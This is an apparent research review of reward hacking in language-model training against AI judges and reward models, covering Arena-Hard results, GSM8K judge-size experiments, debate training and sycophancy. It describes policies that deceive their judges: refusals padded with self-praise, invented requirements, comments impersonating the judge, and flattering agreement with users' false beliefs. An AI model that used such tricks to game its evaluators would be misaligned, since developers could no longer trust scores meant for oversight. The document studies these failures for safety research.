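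The researchers also trained the same Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The resulting policy did well on both creative writing, where it scored 90.8%, and the hard prompts, where it scored 86.2% to o3's 86.8%. These figures include Arena-Hard's style correction. Without it, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other system listed.

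Chance can't explain such results. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 on the hard prompts with two other models' answers held fixed. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the changes mostly canceled out, so the total moved by only about one point. The policy's advantage, by contrast, comes from errors that nearly all favor it.

On the hard prompts, Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it receives, so that it has something to check them against. This safeguard can fail, as in one example where a user asks for a short program that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy's output contains a program along with formatting requirements that the user never set. The judge, GPT-4.1, reproduces the policy's program almost exactly as its own answer, then faults the baseline's answer for ignoring the invented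 requirements. The policy's program wins, but it would not run because it calls a screenshot function that the video library it uses doesn't have.

### The gap closes and the answers get worse

Researchers who use a gold model normally look for overoptimization in the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. That gap is only part of the total error:

proxy score − true quality = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − true quality)

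Suppose that, late in training with a non-reasoning judge, an answer gets a 9 from its training judge and a 2 from the reference judge, and that 2 is what it deserves. The visible gap is 7 and so is the total error. With a reasoning judge, a refused essay gets a 9 from both judges but deserves perhaps a 1. The visible gap is now zero, and the total error has grown to 8. (Apart from the 9s, these numbers are invented.)

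Gao and colleagues expected their method to miss more overoptimization as the proxy approached the gold model in size, but here the proxy had 4 billion parameters and the gold model about 120 billion. A small judge can therefore develop the same weaknesses as a much larger model.

The results also give some evidence of displacement for automated judges. Moving from a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge to a 4-billion-parameter one replaced a failure that the reference judge could detect with one that it couldn't. But the researchers did not count errors at each judge size, so the rates are unknown.

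These results don't show that errors became harder for people to see. Anyone who asked for an essay and received a refusal followed by several paragraphs of self-praise would notice immediately, and the researchers found the strategy by reading outputs. Human evaluators would probably have had a false positive rate close to zero on these answers. The broken screenshot program is a partial exception, since a reader would spot the strange text around it but might have to run the program to find the bug.

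### What the successful judges had in common

The researchers varied the judges' training to find out why some reasoning judges led to such high reference scores. The table compares six judges. Agreement measures how closely each judge matches the reference judge on fixed examples, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement | Outcome according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
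| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, distilled | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled | 89.3 | High scores |

Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without distillation, did no better than non-reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, distillation raised agreement by less than one point but reversed the outcome. The effect of distillation may partly explain the contrast with fiction, since Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges without distillation from their reference judge, which wrote no reasoning to imitate.

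Rubrics were an attempt to pass on the reference judge's standards without its reasoning. For each request, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria, which the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used both in its own training and when training the policy. Its agreement with the reference judge rose to the highest in the table, but the policies it trained still ended up reward hacking. A list written before the judge sees any answer can specify what a good essay should include, but it may not help much against a deception that the list's author did not foresee.

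Longer reasoning also led to higher scores. The researchers distilled three 8-billion-parameter judges from gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The judges' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. The low-effort judge led to more severe reward hacking than the medium-effort one, and policies trained with the high-effort judge scored best on average. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained the low- and medium-effort judges only on examples where gpt-oss-120b had reached the same decision as it did at high effort. The judges therefore differed mainly in the reasoning they imitated, although the low-effort judge was also trained on about a quarter fewer examples.

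Reasoning alone did not prevent overoptimization. An untrained Qwen3-4B model, used as a reasoning judge, soon gave high scores to the policies trained against it, but their scores from the reference judge improved only to a limited extent.

The researchers conclude that a judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. They call a judge effective if the reference judge gives high scores to the policy it trains, but they had found that such policies could earn those scores by deceiving the reference judge. The same experiments may therefore show how to build a judge that trains policies to fool gpt-oss-120b.

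### Did the judges inherit blind spots?

A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably picks up some of its mistakes. If so, a policy trained against the imitating judge can learn to exploit the reference judge's weaknesses without training against the reference judge itself. High reference scores would then be poor evidence of quality, because the policy's answers were selected to satisfy a judge that makes some of the same mistakes.

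Better training could also produce this result without inheritance, by removing flaws that the reference judge doesn't share. Suppose a non-reasoning judge has ten exploitable flaws, only one of which the reference judge shares, and a policy is equally likely to settle on any of them. The chance that its exploit also fools the reference judge is 10%. If better training removes eight of the nine unshared flaws, the chance rises to 50%, even though the judge has inherited nothing, because the policy has fewer other flaws to exploit. If distillation also passes on one more of the reference judge's flaws, the chance becomes two in three.

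The Arena-Hard results partly support both explanations. The Llama policy fooled GPT-4.1 under different instructions and with a different method of comparison, which suggests that it had found a weakness common to many language models. But the Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, despite their high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Their exploits may have depended more on flaws specific to gpt-oss-120b, although the researchers suspect that the starting policies explain the difference. A cleaner test would be to distill judges from two unrelated reference models and check whether each policy mainly fools the reference model behind its own judge.

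GPT-4.1 is also not a fully independent check, because OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favor models trained on text from models related to the judge. The bias averaged 19.3% in one setting where the text came from a model descended from the judge, 8.9% where it came from another model in the same series, and 2.8% where it came from a related model in a different series. These figures measure favoritism rather than deception, but they suggest that a judge from an unrelated family would be a better check.

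Even unrelated judges may become less independent as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A stronger reference judge could therefore catch more errors overall but still miss many of the errors that the training judge misses.

Mahmoud and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b itself as a training judge and saw no such collapse. Their policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, kept improving until the end of training. Their judge checked specific criteria instead of giving one overall score, which may have left less room for persuasion, but the policies and prompts also differed.

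Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted about 53,000 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three reference models rejected. The weak judge made roughly seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required claim, or covered a related topic instead of the precise point. If even stronger models share some of these mistakes, a panel of them will miss those cases. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel and training judges may share such failures, even though the panel's models came from three companies and its verdicts agreed with human experts' about as well as experts agree with one another.

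Problems with known answers don't need a reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems with language models as judges. The judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers, while the share that was correct stayed flat or fell.

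## Mathematics judges of different sizes, where the right answer is known

Wang could count wrong answers because the problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, each with a single numerical answer. A program compares the policy's final number with the answer key. The judge that rewards the policy has no access to the key, so the key can be used to check whether higher scores reflect better mathematics.

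### What an answer key adds

A reference judge can miss an error for the same reason as the judge it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because any mistake they shared with the grader was marked correct.

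Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 10 / 2.89, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

An answer key measures the error rate e without relying on a model's judgment. It doesn't measure f, the share of those errors that a person would accept, and it counts a correct number as right even when the reasoning behind it is bad. These experiments use mathematics as a stand-in for tasks that have no answer key, because a developer who had a key would reward the policy for matching it.

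### Three judge sizes and one small policy

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After some practice on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges were ordinary chat models, mostly with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they stayed fixed throughout. A judge read the problem and the proposed solution and had to say in one word, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was

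1 / (1 + exp(−(aG + b)))

where G is the logarithm of the odds the judge gave to "Yes" over "No". Wang chose the constants a and b before training so that the reward approximated the probability of a correct answer. An answer counted as accepted if its reward passed a threshold, set so that each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. Reinforcement learning ran for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty.

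The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on the held-out problems, from the start of training to step 150.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Accepted by the judge | Correct | Acceptance minus accuracy | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 35 → 91 points | 56 points |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 24 → 66 points | 42 points |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 14 → 25 points | 11 points |

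Acceptance minus accuracy equals the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected, so the wrong but accepted share is at least as large as this difference. With the smallest judge, at least 91 answers in 100 were wrong but accepted by the end. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the policy had mastered the subject, when it had lost almost three quarters of its original accuracy.

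These results are better evidence that scaling removes overoptimization than any reference judge's scores, because the larger judges left fewer answers that were actually wrong. From the smallest judge to the largest, the final error rates were 91%, 75% and 67%. Moving from the smallest to the largest would therefore increase undetected errors only if people's false positive rate f, the share of wrong answers they accept as right, rose by more than about 36% in relative terms. Wang didn't measure how many of the errors people would miss.

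The 1.5-billion-parameter policy showed the same pattern. Its gap between acceptance and accuracy widened by 39 points with the smallest of the three judges, 23 with the middle one and 12 with the largest.

But even the largest judge did not make either policy better at mathematics. To test whether the judge was the cause, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could improve when given more accurate rewards than the judges provided. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge may reflect its own limits or the short training. Neither explains why its accuracy collapsed under the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, because the same training with correct rewards left its accuracy roughly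 unchanged.

Accuracy looked much better during training, when the share of correct answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, the smaller policy rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. During training, a policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, whereas Wang's held-out test always took the most probable word. Training had mostly made the random picks resemble the answers the policy already favored. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random picks but by only 3.5 with the most probable words, a gain that could easily be chance. Training on correct answers produced the same early rise, so the rise was not a sign of reward hacking either.

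### The mistakes that got through

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this with a score of 0.82. As with the fund advice, a reader who followed the explanation without checking the last sum might miss the mistake.

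Wang had an AI agent classify 220 answers that the judges had accepted and the checking program had marked wrong. The first mistake was a wrong approach, such as a missing step, in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. Arithmetic slips accounted for 10 of 40 answers with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 12 of 40 with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 9 of 40 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. They should have become rarer as the judges grew if larger judges let through only subtle errors. These counts give no sign that the larger judges left subtler mistakes, but the samples are small and the categories are crude, since two arithmetic slips can differ a lot in how easy they are to see.

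The judges made mistakes like these before reinforcement learning began, accepting between 16% and 56% of wrong answers, depending on the pairing. In one problem about city populations, where the right answer is 12,000, the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter policy produced two short, fluent solutions that ended in 7,000 and 14,500. The 3-billion-parameter judge rejected the first and accepted the second, with scores of 0.15 and 0.32. By step 22 the policy was answering 1,550, partly because it calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, and its score had risen to 0.68. The policy could raise its score by producing more of the wrong answers that the judge already accepted, without finding a new way to deceive it.

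The same process explains how acceptance could rise under the 7-billion-parameter judge while accuracy stayed at 33%. Some of the rise may have come from correct answers that the judge had previously rejected. But the share of wrong training answers it accepted roughly tripled, from 16% to 47%, as wrong answers that it would have rejected were replaced by wrong answers that it accepted. This is displacement over the course of training, with the judge as the evaluator, and it happened even though a larger judge led to fewer errors than a smaller one.

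Wang also took the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges and tested them on a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters, which hadn't been used to train the policies. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge fooled the Llama judge little more than ordinary wrong answers did, if at all. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more. This fits the idea that better judges mainly lose the flaws that other models don't share.

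Some apparent failures of the largest judge were mistakes by the checking program, which often took the last number in an answer as the final one. When the policy wrote that Bob could shuck "240 oysters in 2 hours", the program read the answer as 2. In a sample of 50 supposedly wrong answers that the 7-billion-parameter judge had accepted from the larger policy, 12 were correct. Across six pairings, only 17 of 300 were correct. The checking program's mistakes made the best judge look worse more than they did the others, because a better judge accepts fewer answers that are really wrong.

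### Judges of similar size from different families

Size explains only part of the difference between judges. The table compares three judges of about the same size, all used to train the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge | Accepted by the judge | Correct | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 11 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 31 points |
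| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 47 points |

Within each family, the larger judge did better. The gap widened by 53 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and by 69 with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so a developer who switches families to get a larger judge could end up with more wrong answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that, within one family, the largest judges were less robust to trivial inputs than mid-sized ones.

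The experiment covers 12 pairings with two to four training runs each, one kind of problem, and judges that could not reason before answering. The Llama and OLMo judges of different sizes also came from different releases, so size may not be the only reason the larger ones did better. Still, the result is consistent with the Meta and Yale experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. That experiment relied on a reference judge, while Wang's used problems with known answers, so Wang's shows that the benefit of size is not just larger models agreeing with one another.

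### A strict judge that became permissive

A result from July 2026 seems to point the other way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used self-play: a model wrote several answers to each GSM8K problem, judged them without the answer key, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou made the models answer tersely, without extended reasoning, which kept their accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model went from accepting 72% of its own answers to accepting 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

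Zhou then compared model sizes on 128 of the problems, using each model's original version as the judge.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 31% → 30% | 65% → 89% |
| 8 billion | 32% → 33% | 44% → 93% |
| 14 billion | 42% → 39% | 60% → 89% |

The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest at first and ended with the highest false positive rate. The final rates differ only slightly and come from few problems, so the ranking may not have reversed, but the judge's large initial advantage had clearly disappeared. Testing these judges on answers from before training would not have helped a developer predict which one would be most reliable afterward.

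The table can't isolate the effect of a larger judge, because the judge and the policy are the same model and grow together. The 14-billion-parameter judge, for example, faced a 14-billion-parameter policy. In another test, Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges of different sizes. After self-play, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, the 8-billion-parameter judge 83% and the 14-billion-parameter judge 77%. Larger judges did better on the same answers, as in Wang's experiment, but even the largest accepted most of the wrong ones. The two larger judges also had an easier task, because the policy had never trained against them, so their figures show only how well mistakes that fool a small judge carry over to bigger ones.

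Zhou also explains why some policies have so much more room to exploit a judge than others. If a is the policy's accuracy, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × false positive rate − a × share of correct answers rejected

The false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. With 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 points, and self-play reached 74. When the same 4-billion-parameter model could reason at length, it solved 84% of a related set of problems. That lowered the limit to 16 points, and the measured gap was 9. In Wang's experiment, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached its limit with the smallest Qwen judge, with a 91-point gap at 9% accuracy. A more accurate policy therefore has a lower limit on its gap, whatever the size of its judge.

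A panel of judges did not solve the problem. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three approved it. When the policy trained against this panel, the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had found weaknesses that the panel's judges shared with each other and with the outside judge.

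Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's did help. Telling the 4-billion-parameter judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, left its false positive rate at 72%. Requiring it to write down an answer first reduced the rate to 1.2%, even though the policy's solution was still in view. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, but the policy's solution had been swaying its verdict. If the judge's own answer is independent, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which is 7% here.

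The judge's size matters again here, because the judge has to be able to do the task. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of a set of coding problems, let a judge pick one, and tested whether it worked. Committing to its own solution first made the 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, widening the gap between approval and success from 59 to 64 points. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap narrowed from 38 to 23 points, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. The method also needs answers that the judge can compare directly with its own, so it would not work in this form for essays or advice.

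### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Developers usually improve their policies and judges at about the same time. If a judge's resistance to overoptimization depends on its own skill, better judges should keep helping. But if it depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy, the benefit of a better judge may disappear once the policy improves too.

Wang designed the pairings to separate these explanations. The measure of a judge's skill was the probability that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its lead was

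log(skill / (1 − skill)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the policy's accuracy before training. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.4 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.5 over the larger policy. If the lead were decisive, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its false positive rate covered half the distance from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90.

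A second pair of pairings gave the same result. Across all 12 pairings, the final depth of the hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and only −0.30 with its lead. But the difference between these correlations is not statistically secure, since its 95% interval reaches zero. Wang included only one judge smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that solved about as many problems as the policy did. It ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, but many other judges also came close to 100%, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a negative lead.

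Both of Wang's policies were weak, and the lead matters more across a wider range of policies. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges, without training any of them to fool a judge. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from the much more capable Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while strong models tended to reason consistently from an early mistake to a tidy conclusion.

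Using a better judge did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost in proportion to its ability to solve problems. On hard problems, accuracy leveled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the solver was strong, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference.

Strong models can let fewer errors through even when their errors are harder to spot, because they make fewer of them. The 72-billion-parameter judge missed 32% of the Llama model's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B would produce fewer undetected errors if its error rate were less than about 39% (0.32/0.83) of the Llama model's. With invented error rates of 50% for the Llama model and 15% for Qwen3-32B, undetected errors would make up 16% of the Llama model's answers and about 12% of Qwen3-32B's.

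### When the policy overtakes its judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of training. This imitates a likely way of building future systems, in which an older model supervises the training of its successor.

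The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the share of favorable verdicts was the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues also found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. This correlation is more informative than the judge's accuracy, because a judge that approved everything would be right 73% of the time if 73% of the answers were correct, even though its verdicts wouldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

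The policy's methods were much cruder than the fluent mistakes in Wang's experiment. It inserted comments that pretended to come from the judge, used authoritative language, and declared some problems flawed. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Anyone reading these solutions would have noticed something odd, but might not have known whether the final number was wrong.

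Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit it faster. This agrees with Wang's results on smaller judges, although here the judge stayed the same size and could do less reasoning.

When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, policies that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those they had trained on. Policies that learned from the judge showed a smaller drop in reward. This suggests that reward hacking can spread easily because a trick that earns a high score from the judge on one problem probably works on many others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

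### Giving the judge a critic

The researchers used debate as a remedy. After the policy solves a problem, a second copy of the same model criticizes the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favor the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore earns more by exposing tricks that the judge would otherwise miss. Because the critic and the solver are the same model, the critic improves as the solver does.

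| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy was modest, at two percentage points, and the comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with correct answers as the reward. The statistics also treat several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak and the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the later decline matters more than a slightly higher peak.

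Adding a third turn, in which the solver replied to the critic, further improved the weakened judge's accuracy, nearly to that of the standard judge with a single critique. However, the weakened judge's critics often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution.

Two simpler changes made the results worse. Reward hacking happened faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored them one at a time, because its choice depended partly on things other than correctness. Reward models may have the same problem, since they usually learn from such comparisons. Making the policy write its solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

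A critic helps a judge only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems without training the models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in the three of five pairings where the critic was clearly better at this, and lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer itself far less often when a critic took part.

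Training the critic also rewards it for exploiting the judge. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored lengthy arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They think debate training will normally end in a hacked judge unless something restrains the debaters. The limits may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error, which can take more than 150 words. A developer without an answer key could notice a critic that wins nearly every time, but would find it much harder to tell whether a given word limit had kept the judge accurate.

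## Sycophancy: when a reward model learns a human bias accurately

In the mathematics experiments, judges failed because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A reward model can also fail by predicting people's choices correctly. If labelers tend to reward agreement or confidence, a model that fits their choices more closely will reward them more consistently too. The policy then learns sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when that makes its answers less accurate.

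### A flattering answer that wins 60% of the time

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. One reply agrees and explains how the body supposedly converts the tissue. The other correctly says that this cannot happen. Suppose labelers prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time.

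As with the mistaken fund advice, the training penalty is smallest when the score gap matches the labelers' preference. Labelers prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time here, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly scores that false reply log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the correct one. The average penalty is then 0.673 per comparison, compared with 0.693 if the scores are equal and 0.754 if the correct reply is 0.41 points ahead.

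Optimization can turn this mild preference into near certainty. Under the formula behind DPO, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of strength τ multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving the agreeing reply by exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the agreeing reply's score minus the other reply's score. The table uses an assumed starting agreement rate of 20% and τ = 0.1.

| Reward model | Score gap | Predicted preference for agreement | Agreeing answers after optimization |
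|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the replies apart | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Partly learns the preference | 0.10 | 52% | 40% |
| Fits the labels perfectly | 0.41 | 60% | 94% |

Best-of-n has the same effect. With 16 samples and a perfectly fitted reward model, the policy returns an agreeing reply 97% of the time, because one such reply among the 16 is enough. If the larger reward model is also the better-fitted one, scaling causes displacement, since most labelers approve of the additional wrong answers.

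Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result for unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any scoring rule. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over all such pairs, are positive.

Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. If they get 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% in the tenth, their average log-odds of winning are about 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 3.89, or −0.02. Very weak optimization would then slightly reduce agreement, but stronger optimization would increase it, because the highest-scoring answers are still the agreeing replies that win 60% of the time.

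### How much people's choices reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

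Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which response the crowdworkers preferred. But no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful responses.

Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones. In three datasets, a language model rated how strongly each response validated the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more validating one minus how often it was the less validating one.

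| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The bias depends on who labels the responses and how. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the winner, since people may favor answers that share their own misconceptions. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also trusted a sycophantic model's ability and integrity more, which is another reason to doubt users' ratings of their own conversations.

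### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This reward model was trained on both human and AI judgments. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples per prompt made the policy less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat the user's mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. The same reward model can reduce some kinds of sycophancy and increase others.

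A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It favored corrections much more often when they explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

The researchers then instructed a policy to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This made the replies more truthful overall, but about 75% of those chosen for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A reward model that always preferred truthful replies would have left about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply even though the samples included a truthful one. The experiment used a single reward model, so it does not show how size affects this failure.

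### Sycophancy in larger policies

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) provided early evidence on how model size affects sycophancy. In its test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Larger language models were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's views.

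Canale ran this test on Qwen2.5 models and found that agreement with users rose from 61% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion. Over the same range, the models also became more truthful, with the share of false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, falling from 53% to 12%. But these pretrained models had not gone through preference training, so a reward model's bias cannot explain the trend.

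*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), however, notes that the finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's models. It also cites a study of 17 language models in which larger models were better at resisting pressure from users.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the larger late increases, from 82% to 94% on Perez and colleagues' test, came in a further stage that rewarded verifiably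 correct answers.

This is good evidence that a policy can learn sycophancy without a reward model. It is weaker evidence about strong optimization against a reward model, because these policies learned directly from comparisons, through DPO or a similar method. A reward that strongly penalized sycophancy should also have reduced the sycophancy left over from earlier training stages. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about Claude 2.

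### Sycophancy in larger reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of reward model sizes in *One Bias After Another*. They kept only questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score. They then added a user's suggestion that a wrong option was right, and measured how often the reward model scored that option highest instead.

| Reward model | Switches to the user's wrong answer |
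|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58% |

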